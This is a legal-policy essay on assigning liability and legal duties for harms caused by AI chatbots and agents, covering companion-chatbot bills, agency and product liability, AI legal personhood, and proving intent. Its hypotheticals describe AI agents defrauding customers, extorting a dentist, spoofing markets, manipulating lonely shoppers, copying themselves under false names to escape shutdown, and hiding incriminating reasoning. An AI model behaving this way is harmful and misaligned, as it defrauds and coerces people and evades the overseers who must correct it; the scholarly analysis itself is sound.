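A sexual conversation between consenting adults is lawful, so there is no human prohibition to extend to a chatbot that has one with an adult. Encouraging an adult to commit suicide is a crime in England, where the offence protects people of any age. American legislators have less freedom to ban such encouragement. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse who had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves. The court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide as a violation of free speech, but upheld the ban on assisting it.

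The House version of the GUARD Act, given in *GUARD Act* (2026) from Representative Blake Moore's office, would punish releasing a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces suicide", whatever the user's age. The Senate version protects only minors and leaves out "encourages". The House version covers more at-risk people, but it is more open to the Minnesota court's objection. It might also deter a company from letting a terminally ill adult discuss assisted dying where assisted dying is legal. A duty of care would suit adults better, since it could require a chatbot to offer help to someone in crisis without forbidding discussion of suicide.

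Age checks also burden adults, who gain nothing from them. The Senate bill would freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult, for example with a government identity document. People who tell a companion things they tell nobody else have good reason to dislike that. The bill would require operators to collect as little data as they can and forbid them to share or sell it, which would reduce the risk of exposure but not remove it.

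An adult can also have a sexual conversation with a chatbot that plays a child. Quartz reports that in May 2025, 28 attorneys general complained that Meta's assistant let adults "practice sexual grooming of children on an AI victim". The word "practice" makes this an indirect-duty argument, which needs evidence that such users become more likely to approach real children. The research on childlike dolls is too limited to settle that question for dolls, let alone for chatbots. A legislator who wants to act now could forbid companies from offering such characters on the ground that selling them shows contempt for children. The law could leave users' private conversations alone until someone has studied what those users do afterwards.

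## Choosing who owes the duty: the user, the company or the AI system

The laws and bills on companion chatbots mostly put the duty on the company that releases or runs the chatbot. That approach is easy to defend when the company knows what its product does. Choosing who owes the duty is harder when an AI agent does something unlawful that nobody requested or knew about.

Suppose a small firm sells water filters online, and its sales manager tells an AI agent to raise sales by a tenth this quarter. The agent tests different emails and finds that people buy more often when it falsely tells them the filter removes lead. It sends this claim to the whole mailing list, and 4,000 people each pay $150 for a filter. Nobody at the firm reads the emails. The Law Commission (2025), which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives a similar example in which an AI system that writes to a company's investors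 learns that false statements persuade more of them.

The duty not to deceive these customers could fall on the manager who used the agent, the firm that deployed it, the company that developed it, or the agent itself.

### What existing law asks of people and companies

The manager's duty would come from the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Saying that she could not have foreseen the lie would be a weak excuse because, as the Law Commission points out, a harm can be foreseeable even if it is very unlikely and nobody can explain how it happened. But if she set sensible limits and checked a sample of the emails, she was not careless, and the customers cannot recover anything from her. Negligence also fits fraud badly because American law imposes no general duty to avoid carelessly causing financial loss, as *Law-Following AI*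 notes, though it makes exceptions for some careless statements in business.

The firm is easier to hold responsible, at least to its customers. It sold them a filter that it said would remove lead, so they should be able to get their money back under contract law. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that a business cannot escape a contract made by its AI agent just because it did not know what the agent was doing. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges and lawyers, issued a statement on harm that nobody intended. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the panel similarly found that a business cannot avoid responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the panel's earlier ones.

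But a refund treats the lie as a broken promise and may cost the firm little more than its profit on the sales. If a human salesman had told the lie, the customers could also have sued the firm for his fraud. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior to extend this principle to AI agents. Lior would impose strict liability and allow one AI agent to have several principals, such as its developer and the business that deployed it.

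An AI agent does not fit the existing doctrine well. *AI Agents and the Law* explains that an agent in law agrees to act under the principal's control, and software does not agree to anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the facts can still resemble agency, because the deployer configures the system, gives it credentials and presents it to the public. A court might overlook the lack of consent, but it would find it harder to hold a deployer liable when the system has done nothing unlawful, because an employer's liability depends on an unlawful act by the employee. If no law forbids an AI agent to lie, the filter firm is not liable under this doctrine when its agent lies.

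The developer's duty would come mainly from product liability. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the directive makes the producer strictly liable for a defect, including one that results from what the system learned after its release. If a claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes a defect. The directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for money wasted on a useless filter.

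A developer could also argue that it did not know how the firm would use its model. According to Legal IT Insider, the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee. But after Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a homicide tip, a developer would struggle to argue that a lie about water filters was unforeseeable. The customers may find it harder to work out which company to sue. The Law Commission describes supply chains in which different firms prepare the data, train the model, adapt it to a task and build it into a product.

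The agent itself cannot be a defendant under current law. The Law Commission called granting it legal personality a "perhaps radical" option, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, Chesterman (2020) considers giving AI systems obligations but no rights, and objects that a wrongdoer who cannot own property cannot pay damages. Punishing the agent would also achieve little, because a regulator can recall a faulty product without finding it guilty, and a fine would change an AI system's behaviour only if its programming made it seek economic gain.

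Chesterman thinks people often overstate the gaps in existing law, and the filter case partly supports this, since the customers can probably get a refund. The Law Commission adds that a gap is not necessarily a fault, because the law also provides no remedy for some harm done by people. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes narrowing the gaps without creating a new kind of defendant, by treating how an AI system operates as evidence of human fault. For example, if the filter firm's logs showed the agent testing false claims for six weeks, the customers could argue that a careful manager would have noticed. But a careful firm would still escape liability for a fraud that it would have had to pay for if a salesman had committed it.

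### The fictive approach and the actual approach

If AI systems have no legal duties, an instruction to build AI that follows the law does not require designers to prevent the lie about the filters. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) calls this the Law-Grounding Problem and compares two solutions.

Under the fictive approach, an AI agent "breaks the law" if it does something that would have been illegal for a human. Saying that the sales agent committed fraud means that a human who sent those emails would have committed fraud. This gives the designer a standard to build to, although the agent still has no duties.

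O'Keefe sees several advantages in this approach. Legislators would not have to make AI systems legal persons or invent a new legal category for them. It also matches how people talk, since someone who says "Claude committed copyright infringement" probably means it in this sense. Lawyers already reason this way about immunity. The King of England may be immune from prosecution, but lawyers can still say whether he acted unlawfully by asking what would follow if he were not immune. *Superintelligence and Law* makes the related practical point that AI agents' behaviour will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status.

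Under the actual approach, the law places duties on the AI agent itself. An agent could then literally violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, just as a human can. O'Keefe prefers this approach in some cases, mainly because AI agents may come to act in ways that no human can. They might copy themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once, erase their own memories or communicate in artificial languages. A judge using the fictive approach would have to imagine a human doing these things.

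For instance, one copy of the sales agent might read a laboratory report showing that the filter does not remove lead, write a sales script saying that it does, and delete its own memory. A second copy, which has never seen the report, then sends the script to customers. It is hard to say whether a human who did this would have known that the claim was false, because humans cannot split into copies. But a company can do much the same by keeping its chemists away from its sales staff, so a judge could compare the agent to an organisation instead. The actual approach would not settle which copy's knowledge counts either, but it would let courts develop an answer for AI agents directly, without extending an analogy in each new case.

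O'Keefe's next reason is that legislators will want some laws that apply only to AI agents, such as a ban on copying themselves without permission. A human cannot break such a law, so we cannot use the fictive approach to tell when an AI agent has broken it. This is a good objection to the fictive approach as a complete definition of lawful AI, but it is a weaker reason to place duties on AI agents, because a legislature can usually place the new duty on a company. California did so when it required the operators of companion chatbots to remind children that they are talking to a machine.

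The actual approach would also supply the wrongful act that employer-style liability requires. If the sales agent had a duty not to defraud people, it would have breached that duty, and a court could hold the filter firm liable for the breach. O'Keefe accepts that the law could extend the fiction to this case, but counts not needing that change as an advantage of the actual approach. A legislature could make the change in one sentence, by making a business liable for its AI agent's conduct as it would be for an employee's. Judges have less freedom to invent such a rule, so O'Keefe's argument carries more weight with them.

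Finally, O'Keefe thinks the actual approach leaves legislatures more options, because they could more easily give rights to an entity that the law already recognises. Anyone who thinks AI systems should never have rights would see this as a drawback.

The fictive approach is enough for the filter fraud, since a human salesman could have sent the same emails and the law already defines what he would have done wrong. The case for the actual approach will be stronger when AI agents regularly do things that no employee or company could do.

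### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI*, a legal actor is an entity that has legal duties and whose actions the law treats as its own. An AI agent could be one without having rights. The law already grants rights without duties, since it protects people in comas, corpses and some rivers without expecting them to perform duties. The article argues that the law can also impose duties without granting rights, on anything that can reason about legal duties and change its behaviour accordingly. It accepts that after a stabbing we should blame the stabber and not the knife, but argues that if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

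*Law-Following AI* suggests that legislators could regulate the people who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents, as well as placing duties on the agents themselves. For example, a company that deployed an agent might be strictly liable if the agent was not designed to follow the law. The article also suggests that developers and deployers might have to pay for purely financial losses when their agents act criminally. That would help the filter customers, whose loss negligence law might not cover.

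Even so, liability after the event may not be enough. *Law-Following AI* points out that unlawful behaviour may be hard to detect, that a company may have too little money to pay, and that immunity often protects governments and their officials. Insurance may also weaken the incentive to be careful. In their report on a workshop about law-following AI, O'Keefe and colleagues note that insurance does not seem to have made companies improve their cybersecurity.

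They add that it could be unjust to hold a principal fully responsible when an agent uses criminal means to carry out an innocent instruction, as happened at the filter firm. That is a good reason not to convict the sales manager of fraud, but a poor one for excusing the firm from compensating customers, because employers already pay for frauds by employees they had no reason to distrust.

Critics object that blaming the agent would draw attention away from the people who built it, a recurring concern at the workshop. *Law-Following AI* replies that calling an AI agent an actor describes its developers' conduct more accurately, because they have created and released something that can act and should have to make sure it follows the law. This answers the concern about attention but does less to address Chesterman's warning that companies would have an incentive to shift their risks onto AI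 systems, as investors already use companies to limit what they can lose. A statute that makes AI agents legal actors would therefore need to specify that an agent's liability does not reduce anyone else's.

An AI agent may also need some rights to receive a fair trial. Workshop participants argued that a court could not properly decide whether an AI agent had breached a duty unless the agent had rights such as legal representation, an appeal and certain defences. O'Keefe and colleagues write that this "seems correct", but they think an AI agent could still have many fewer rights than most legal persons.

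Whether the agent needs its own lawyer may depend on who must compensate the people it deceives. If the filter firm must, it has every reason to argue that the emails were accurate. But if a finding against the agent would spare the firm from paying, the firm would rather the agent lost, and the court might hear only one side. So a rule that keeps the firm liable would also give the agent some of the protection that procedural rights would provide.

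The most uncomfortable objection to giving AI systems legal duties but no rights is that the main precedent is slavery. *Law-Following AI* raises this objection itself, calls the precedent "troublesome" and says it is no model for AI. It suggests that no class of people has had legal duties without rights since abolition, because everyone who can respond to legal reasoning is human and therefore entitled to rights.

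Slavery was wrong because it denied people rights they were entitled to. The comparison therefore counts against making AI systems legal actors, with duties but no rights, only if they have interests that the law should protect. Nobody knows whether they do. But the proposal relies on their ability to understand and follow law, and until now everything with that ability has also deserved rights. A legislature that made AI systems legal actors should therefore treat their lack of rights as provisional. *Law-Following AI* also doubts that people would keep withholding rights indefinitely once AI agents became important in economic and social life.

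### A fund that can be sued

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, offers a much less troubling precedent from Spanish law, which recognises *entidades sin personalidad jurídica* (entities without legal personality). These include investment funds, the community of owners in a block of flats, and a dead person's estate that the heirs have not yet accepted. Such an entity has its own tax number, can hold assets separately from the people connected with it, and can be sued or fined in its own name. Hernandez Delgado finds a similar arrangement in Britain's authorised unit trusts, a kind of investment fund.

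On this model the sales agent would have a tax number, a human or corporate representative and its own fund, perhaps financed by part of its revenue. The defrauded customers would claim from the fund, which would address Chesterman's objection that an entity without property cannot pay damages. A Spanish investment fund cannot operate until the securities regulator has authorised it. An AI agent could need similar approval, which the regulator would review whenever the developer substantially retrained the agent.

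But it could leave the customers worse off. One feature Hernandez Delgado looks for is that people connected with the entity are not automatically liable themselves. The 4,000 customers paid $150 each, or $600,000 in all. If the agent's fund held $100,000 and they could claim from nobody else, each would get back $25. A legislator could require a larger fund or compulsory insurance, or let customers claim the rest from the firm.

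The Spanish entities also act through people who can read a statute and decide to obey it. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, make a similar point about lawsuits that name an object as the defendant, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). Such a suit lets a court decide who owns the wine when the owner is absent or unknown, but it gives the casks no duties. The Spanish example shows that a court can order payment from a fund that is not a person, but not that software can owe a duty. Hernandez Delgado considers the legal part of the proposal feasible and is more doubtful that engineers can make AI agents comply reliably.

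### Tools or trading partners

Ayres and Balkin do not consider AI programs responsible for anything. They call them "risky agents without intentions" and describe the humans who use them as the real parties in interest. *Law-Following AI* quotes another work in which Balkin says that critics of an algorithm "are criticizing the Rabbi, not the Golem". He is comparing the algorithm to the clay servant that a rabbi brings to life in Jewish legend.

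On this view, people can be liable for what an AI agent does on their behalf, for training or supervising it carelessly, and for hosting it when they should know that it may cause harm. Replacing a human agent with software should not lower anyone's duty of care. This principle would make the filter firm pay for the fraud, but applying it requires asking what the firm would have owed if a salesman had sent the emails. Ayres and Balkin also want the law to presume that AI programs intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do, which brings their position close to the fictive approach. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly conclude that the law can attribute an AI agent's conduct to people and companies, and so achieve what supporters of AI personhood want without making AI systems legal persons.

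In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AI systems should have rights to make contracts, own property and sue. They mean systems that are at least as capable as humans and pursue their own goals over long periods. Such a system would already expect its owner to switch it off or retrain it if its goals differed from the owner's. Threatening it with punishment for breaking the law would add little deterrence, so they think legal duties alone would not control it.

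To explain how rights could help, they model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and AI systems can each attack the other side or leave it alone:

- If both leave each other alone, each gets 3,000.
- If one attacks and the other does not, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.
- If both attack, each gets 1,000.

Both sides therefore attack, but with enforceable contracts they could trade instead. Each trade earns each side only 3, but they can keep trading. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

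This calculation gives future trades the same value as trades today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future trades would generally only increase the number needed, but it could also make trade worth less than an attack however long it continued. If each trade is worth δ times the one before, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Parties that trade thousands of times a day could easily be that patient, but an AI system that expects its owner to replace it tomorrow might not be. Even when trade is worth more, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, because otherwise it gets nothing. Contract rights therefore make peace possible in this model but don't guarantee it.

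Rights would also make duties easier to enforce. An AI system with money could pay fines in proportion to its offences, and a regulator could bar it from some kinds of business. *Law-Following AI* proposes training agents to treat compliance as a goal, whereas Salib and Goldstein would also give them money and rights they could lose by breaking the law. Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI system might use its earnings to become too powerful to control, so they would pair rights with duties, such as a duty not to improve its own abilities without human oversight.

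The proposal does not suit the agent that sold the filters. That agent was pursuing its employer's sales target, and a fine would not deter it unless it had also come to want money for itself. Retraining it or switching it off would be cheaper and more effective. Rights might make sense for an AI system with lasting goals that its owner could not easily change, but legislators should have good evidence that a system is like this before they let it accumulate property.

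Treating AI as a tool works poorly when nobody controls the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses AI systems that escape their owners or become "orphans" when the person responsible for them disappears. Suppose the filter firm goes bankrupt while its agent is still running on rented servers, sending the same emails and taking orders. Ayres and Balkin's rule about hosting might apply to the company that owns the servers, and a court could order it to switch the agent off. But if the agent had copied itself to other servers under false names, the owners of those servers might not know it was there. Then only the agent could stop the emails, and a legal duty to stop would help only if its developer had trained it to obey the law even without an owner.

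## Applying laws that require intent or knowledge

In October 2014 the artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo set a program called the Random Darknet Shopper to shop on Agora, an online black market. It had $100 in Bitcoin to spend each week. It picked one item at random, bought it and had the seller post it to a gallery in St. Gallen, Switzerland, where the artists displayed whatever arrived. According to Kunsthaus Zurich's *Refuse to be Human* (2021), the sixth order was a pack of ten ecstasy pills.

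The public prosecutor's office seized the work in January 2015, the day after the show closed. Dazed reports that the office dropped the case three months later and returned everything except the pills, which the authorities had tested and destroyed. Vice describes all the other purchases as legal, but that seems doubtful, since Splinter's *Robots are starting to break the law* mentions a forged Hungarian passport.

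According to the artists' blog, as quoted by Vice, the prosecutor reasoned that possessing the ecstasy was a reasonable way to start a public debate, and that the questions raised were interesting enough to justify exhibiting it despite a small risk to other people. That reasoning did not require anyone to decide who had bought the drugs or what the buyer had intended. Possession was also the easier charge. Weisskopf told Vice that the artists had never possessed the drugs, because possession usually means having drugs in your pockets, but that defence is weak because the artists had put the drugs in a display case.

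The purchase is harder to fit into criminal law, because the artists did not know what the program would buy and the program chose without regard to what the item was. Splinter quotes Calo, who surveyed the American robot cases, as arguing that the artists could defend themselves against a law that forbids "knowingly" buying drugs. He argued that they might well be guilty under a law that forbids buying them recklessly, since they had sent the program somewhere it was almost certain to break the law. He added that leaving it there until it found contraband was hard to distinguish from intent.

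A driver who kills a pedestrian may be guilty of murder if he meant to, of manslaughter if he was racing, and of no crime if the pedestrian stepped out too suddenly for any driver to stop. The death is the same in each case, but the driver's liability depends partly on his state of mind. This mental element is the hardest part of a prohibition to apply to a machine because, although witnesses can describe what the machine did, it is unclear whether it has a state of mind.

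Lagioia and Sartor (2020), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, give a good reason to consider a machine's state of mind as well as the damage it causes. They compare two medical robots, each of which kills a patient with a drug. The first had no information that the patient was allergic, while the second had that information and gave the drug anyway, perhaps to save the cost of an expensive treatment. Better medical records would make the first robot safer but would only make the second more effective at killing patients.

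### What it would mean for a program to intend something

Participants at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI in Cambridge discussed two ways to decide what someone's state of mind is. Realists try to find out what the person actually experienced. Interpretivists ask which beliefs and aims would best explain and predict what the person does. O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants split evenly between the two approaches for humans. For AI systems, most favoured some form of interpretivism, though many doubted that AI systems have mental states at all.

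Someone can consistently be a realist about people and an interpretivist about software, because they know from their own case that people have experiences but have no such knowledge about a program. Interpretivism can seem too generous, since even a thermostat behaves as if it wants the room to be at 20 degrees. An interpretivist can reply that the thermostat's wiring explains its behaviour just as well, so talk of wanting adds nothing. A large AI model is different because nobody can predict what it will do by reading the billions of numbers inside it.

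Lagioia and Sartor look for states inside the machine that function as beliefs and intentions, whether or not the machine experiences anything. They divide the guilty mind into awareness and will. They consider a system aware of a situation if it takes in the facts, combines them with what it has stored and predicts what will happen next, as a chess computer does. For will, they use the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory that an intention is a plan someone has committed to after weighing beliefs and desires.

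Programmers have built software on this model, with separate stores for beliefs, goals and plans. Suppose a user tells such a program to spend fifteen minutes finding the cheapest copy of a song and then buy it. When the time is up, its belief store records which seller is cheapest, and it has selected a plan to buy from that seller. Lagioia and Sartor would say the program intends to buy the song. This test is clear for software with labelled stores, but a language model has no separate store of intentions for an investigator to inspect.

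A machine with intentions might still not deserve punishment, because criminal responsibility also requires an ability to respond to reasons. Lagioia and Sartor compare a system that merely weighs penalties against profits to a psychopath who understands the law but has no conscience. Courts generally hold such people responsible, so Lagioia and Sartor conclude that a machine would not need a conscience to be responsible either. They would let legislators decide whether to punish machines by asking whether punishment would deter the machines. That is sensible, because the comparison with psychopaths removes one objection to punishing a machine but gives no reason to do it.

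### A program that cancels its own orders

Suppose a trading program holds ten wheat futures contracts, each for 5,000 bushels, and offers them at a cent a bushel above the market price. It then enters bids to buy 500 contracts just below the market price. Other traders mistake the bids for real demand and pay the extra cent. Half a second later the program cancels the bids, having made an extra $500.

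Since 2010, American law has forbidden spoofing in futures markets, which means bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before anyone accepts. The intent is essential because honest high-speed traders also cancel most of their orders as prices move, so their bids and cancellations may look much the same as a spoofer's.

The easiest way to meet an intent requirement is to find the intent in a human. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia, the first trader prosecuted under the ban. The programmer who had written his software testified that Coscia wanted it to act like a decoy. The jury didn't have to attribute intent to the software, because it was doing what Coscia had ordered. Lagioia and Sartor reach the same result through the doctrine of innocent agency, under which someone who uses a child to commit a theft is guilty of the theft himself.

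A human's intent to commit one crime can sometimes also make him liable for another he did not plan. If the artists had sent their program to buy drugs and it had bought weapons, a court in some countries could hold them responsible for the weapons too, provided the purchase was a natural and probable consequence of their plan.

But the firm may have planned nothing unlawful. It may have told a learning program to maximise profit, and the program may have discovered spoofing by trial and error. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI Crime'*, describe a trading agent that manipulates markets despite its designer's best efforts, so that no human or machine can legitimately be punished. If a court pretended that the firm's manager had intended the spoofing, it would convict her of something she did not do. If it insisted on proof of her intent, it would reward firms that avoided learning how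 their programs made money. Proof of recklessness would not satisfy a law that requires intent to cancel the orders.

### Inferring intent from instructions, training and behaviour

Juries infer a human trader's intentions from evidence because nobody can observe them directly, and *Law-Following AI* proposes doing the same for AI agents. A court might treat an agent as knowing any information it received while running, and perhaps also information from its later training or facts that appeared often in its original training data. This resembles the rule that a corporation has notice of what is in its own records. Instructions are good evidence of intent because developers train AI systems to follow them.

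The rule about knowledge attributes too much knowledge to the agent. A model given a 900-page rulebook with its task may never use page 412. It is fair to hold the firm to the contents of that page, since the firm chose to supply the book, but less convincing to say the model knowingly broke the rule printed there.

Lagioia and Sartor discuss a presumption from criminal law that someone who acts with full awareness intends any highly likely result that he could have anticipated. Ayres and Balkin want a similar presumption for AI programs. It works well enough for a robot that gives a patient a drug it has identified as fatal. It would work badly for spoofing, because an honest program that cancels 95 of every 100 bids can predict those cancellations as well as a spoofing program can. The honest program differs in that it places bids it is prepared to have accepted.

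An investigator can test for that difference by running a copy of the program in a simulated market. The test can be repeated many times under identical conditions, which is impossible with a human trader. If the program stops entering large bids when it has nothing to sell, and always withdraws them before anyone could accept, it is hard to believe that the bids had an honest purpose. However, Lagioia and Sartor warn that the program's configuration at the time of the offence may no longer be available. A program that learns from every trade may have changed before the investigator can copy it.

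*Law-Following AI* suggests letting juries weigh the instructions, the agent's general tendencies, what its developers tolerated and the details of the incident together. The approach comes from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who proposed it for corporations. Each side tells a story about the conduct, and the jury infers the state of mind it finds most likely. The drawback is that jurors learned to read intentions by living among people, and that experience may mislead them about software. A person who repeats a trick 3,000 times in a day seems determined to cheat, but a program may repeat an innocent mistake just as often.

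### Reading what the system wrote

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. *Law-Following AI* compares this text to a person's written explanation of what he was doing and why. If the trading program had written that it would place large bids to create the appearance of demand and then cancel them, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of intent.

However, the written reasoning may leave out evidence of intent or knowledge. *Law-Following AI* accepts that it is unclear how accurately this text reflects a model's thinking, and advises caution before treating a model as innocent because it wrote nothing incriminating. Training could make this worse. If a developer penalised a model for writing about forbidden shortcuts, the model might learn to keep taking them without mentioning them.

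A model's written reasoning is therefore much better evidence of intent than of its absence. A written plan to deceive other traders is still strong evidence against the program, although a lawyer might argue that the model was only considering the idea. The lack of such a plan should carry little weight, especially if the model was penalised in training for writing such plans.

Using a program's written reasoning as evidence in court could also make that reasoning less reliable. A trading firm worried about prosecution might train its program not to write down incriminating plans, much as some managers tell their staff not to put things in emails. Courts could discourage this by treating it like destroying documents and letting a jury assume that the missing reasoning would have hurt the firm. They would first need to know how the firm had trained its program.

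Lagioia and Sartor also suggest that a system might lie about its internal states when the truth would reduce its profits. A trading program trained only to maximise profit has an obvious reason to do so.

### Looking inside the system

Interpretability research tries to connect the numbers inside an AI model with concepts that people understand. *Law-Following AI* suggests that this research might eventually reveal whether a model foresaw a consequence, which would be evidence of knowledge, or treated it as a reason to act, which would be evidence of intent. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a system that would log an AI's beliefs, desires and probability estimates as they change.

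Researchers would have to show that the wheat program made its bids because of their effect on other traders. Finding a prediction that the bids would be cancelled would not be enough, because an honest program could make the same prediction. Researchers might suppress the part of the model that predicts how other traders will react and see whether the large bids stop.

That would be better evidence than a confession if researchers had identified the right part. But the same part might also help the model estimate prices, so suppressing it could stop honest bids too. A jury would need experts to judge this, and the experts who know the model best will usually work for its developer, so a court should let the other side's experts repeat the test. Until such tests are reliable, they are more useful for finding a dangerous program before it trades than for convicting anyone afterwards.

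### Doing without intent

Ayres and Balkin think the law should mostly stop looking for a program's intentions. When a law requires a human to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, they would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. When people already face a stricter standard, such as an investment adviser's duty to a client, that standard would still apply when they use a program.

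Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why the law considers a person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for threats must show that he was at least aware of the risk that others would find his words threatening. Otherwise, people unsure what counts as a threat might keep quiet about things they were entitled to say. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

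They apply this to libel. An American public figure who sues a human author must show "actual malice", meaning that the author knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A language model that invents a list of someone's crimes has no malice, so they would ask whether its designers had tested it properly and installed reasonable filters. A user who asks for damaging claims about a public figure, whether or not they are true, and publishes them would still have actual malice.

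Companies do censor themselves, which weakens this argument. A developer that may have to pay for an honest mistake can make its chatbot refuse to discuss public figures at all, and users will lose accurate answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin consider these users' interests, but point out that the law does not excuse a malicious libel just because readers wanted to read it. That does not answer the objection, since the law requires malice in order to protect honest mistakes, partly for readers' benefit. The objection matters less for trading programs, because the public loses little if these programs trade more cautiously.

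*Law-Following AI* describes a version in which the AI agent itself would commit an offence if it did the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. To avoid confusion with the human crime, the law could mark the new one with an asterisk, as in "deceptive business practice*". This standard suits fraud, because a false statement that costs someone money is harmful whatever the speaker intended.

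Removing the intent requirement works poorly for spoofing, because the rest of the offence is entering an order and cancelling it, which honest traders do routinely. A legislature can remove the mental-state element only if the rest of the offence still describes something worth forbidding. For spoofing, the legislature would have to describe the misleading bids in some other way.

According to Ayres and Balkin, a bill that Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023 would have replaced the requirement of a guilty state of mind in securities law with strict liability, unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. A court would have examined the firm's precautions instead of whether its program had a guilty state of mind. Congress did not pass the bill. A similar rule for wheat futures would at least give the firm a reason to find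 out how its program made that extra $500.

Nerantzi and Sartor prefer deterrence to blame, and would keep deterrence separate from criminal law. They argue that a machine can treat penalties as costs even if nobody can meaningfully blame it. This is more plausible for a trading program than for most AI agents, because a trading program already measures its results in money. But if regulators caught one spoofing attempt in 100, the fine would have to exceed $50,000 to make a $500 gain unprofitable on average. A program that learned only from experience would also be rewarded 99 times for every time it was punished, so its developer would have to build the expected fine into its training.

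The European Union's AI Act bans certain harmful uses of "purposefully manipulative" techniques. The European Commission's guidelines, as quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues, apply this ban to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show how the Commission reads the law. On this reading, "purposefully" describes how a technique works on its target and does not require that a human intended the manipulation.

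The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI is oddly worded, but it is reasonable to apply it even when no person intended the manipulation. Suppose a shopping assistant learns that lonely customers spend their rent money if it threatens to stop talking to them. The customers are harmed just as much if no manager thought of the idea. The Act lists whether an infringement was intentional or negligent among the factors for setting the fine, so a company that tested for manipulation and missed it can expect to pay less than one that planned it. Without this, the rule would be harsh, since fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

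## Drafting a rule that covers what machines do

Legislators have used five techniques to write rules for what AI systems do. They have widened definitions, asked whether the same act would be a crime if a human did it, ruled out the defense that the AI acted on its own, banned companies from offering a service, and told developers to consider whether their models tend to break the law. Most of these texts date from 2024 or later, so judges have had little chance to interpret them.

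Suppose a small firm that buys and resells web addresses tells an AI agent to make as much money as it can. The agent works out from old forum posts that a dentist who owns a valuable address is having an affair. It emails her, threatening to tell her husband unless she pays the firm $20,000, and she pays. Nobody at the firm asked for this or read the email. Under ordinary law the dentist can probably get her money back, because the firm has no right to keep a payment obtained by a threat. But it is hard to say that anyone has committed extortion, and she may get no compensation for her distress.

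### Widening a definition

The simplest technique is to add machines, or what machines make, to an existing definition, as Houston did when it added "anthropomorphic" devices to its arcade ordinance. Utah did something similar for sexual extortion. The Utah Legislature's *The Impact of GenAI on Public Safety* explains that extortionists used to need an intimate picture from the victim but can now generate one. A 2025 bill therefore extended the offence to images and videos that generative AI creates.

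This amendment changes which pictures the law covers but not who can commit the crime. The Utah Code defines a "person" for criminal purposes as an individual, a corporation, a government, a partnership or an unincorporated association. If the agent had threatened the dentist with a fake nude photograph, the amended law would cover the picture, but a prosecutor would still have to find a person who made the threat.

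A legislature could add AI systems to the definition of "person". An AI agent could then commit extortion, and a court might hold the firm using it liable as its employer. But the same word appears in laws that allow a person to sue, vote on a company's affairs or apply for a permit, so the amendment might give software rights that nobody had debated. Adding "or an AI system" after "a person" in the extortion statute alone would be safer. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the agent intended to obtain the money by a threat.

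### "If committed by a human"

The second technique puts the fictive approach into a statute. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have applied to very large AI models and was meant to prevent "critical harm". One kind of critical harm was mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, caused by a model that acted with limited human oversight and whose conduct "would, if committed by a human, constitute a crime" requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. FastDemocracy's *SB 1047* (2024) records that the governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

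New York's legislature used almost the same clause in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in June 2025. California tried again with SB 53, enacted that September. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), replaces the general reference to crimes with a list: "murder, assault, extortion, or theft, including theft by false pretense". New York has since adopted California's wording. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

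A list is easier to apply, because a developer can look up four crimes instead of searching the whole penal code for offences with a mental-state element. But it leaves gaps. An agent that burned down an empty port and destroyed $2 billion of property would have committed arson if it were human, but arson is not on the list. The law would cover the fire only if the agent had also carried out a cyberattack or evaded its developer's or user's control, which the statute lists separately. SB 1047 also covered soliciting or aiding a crime, which the later laws don't mention.

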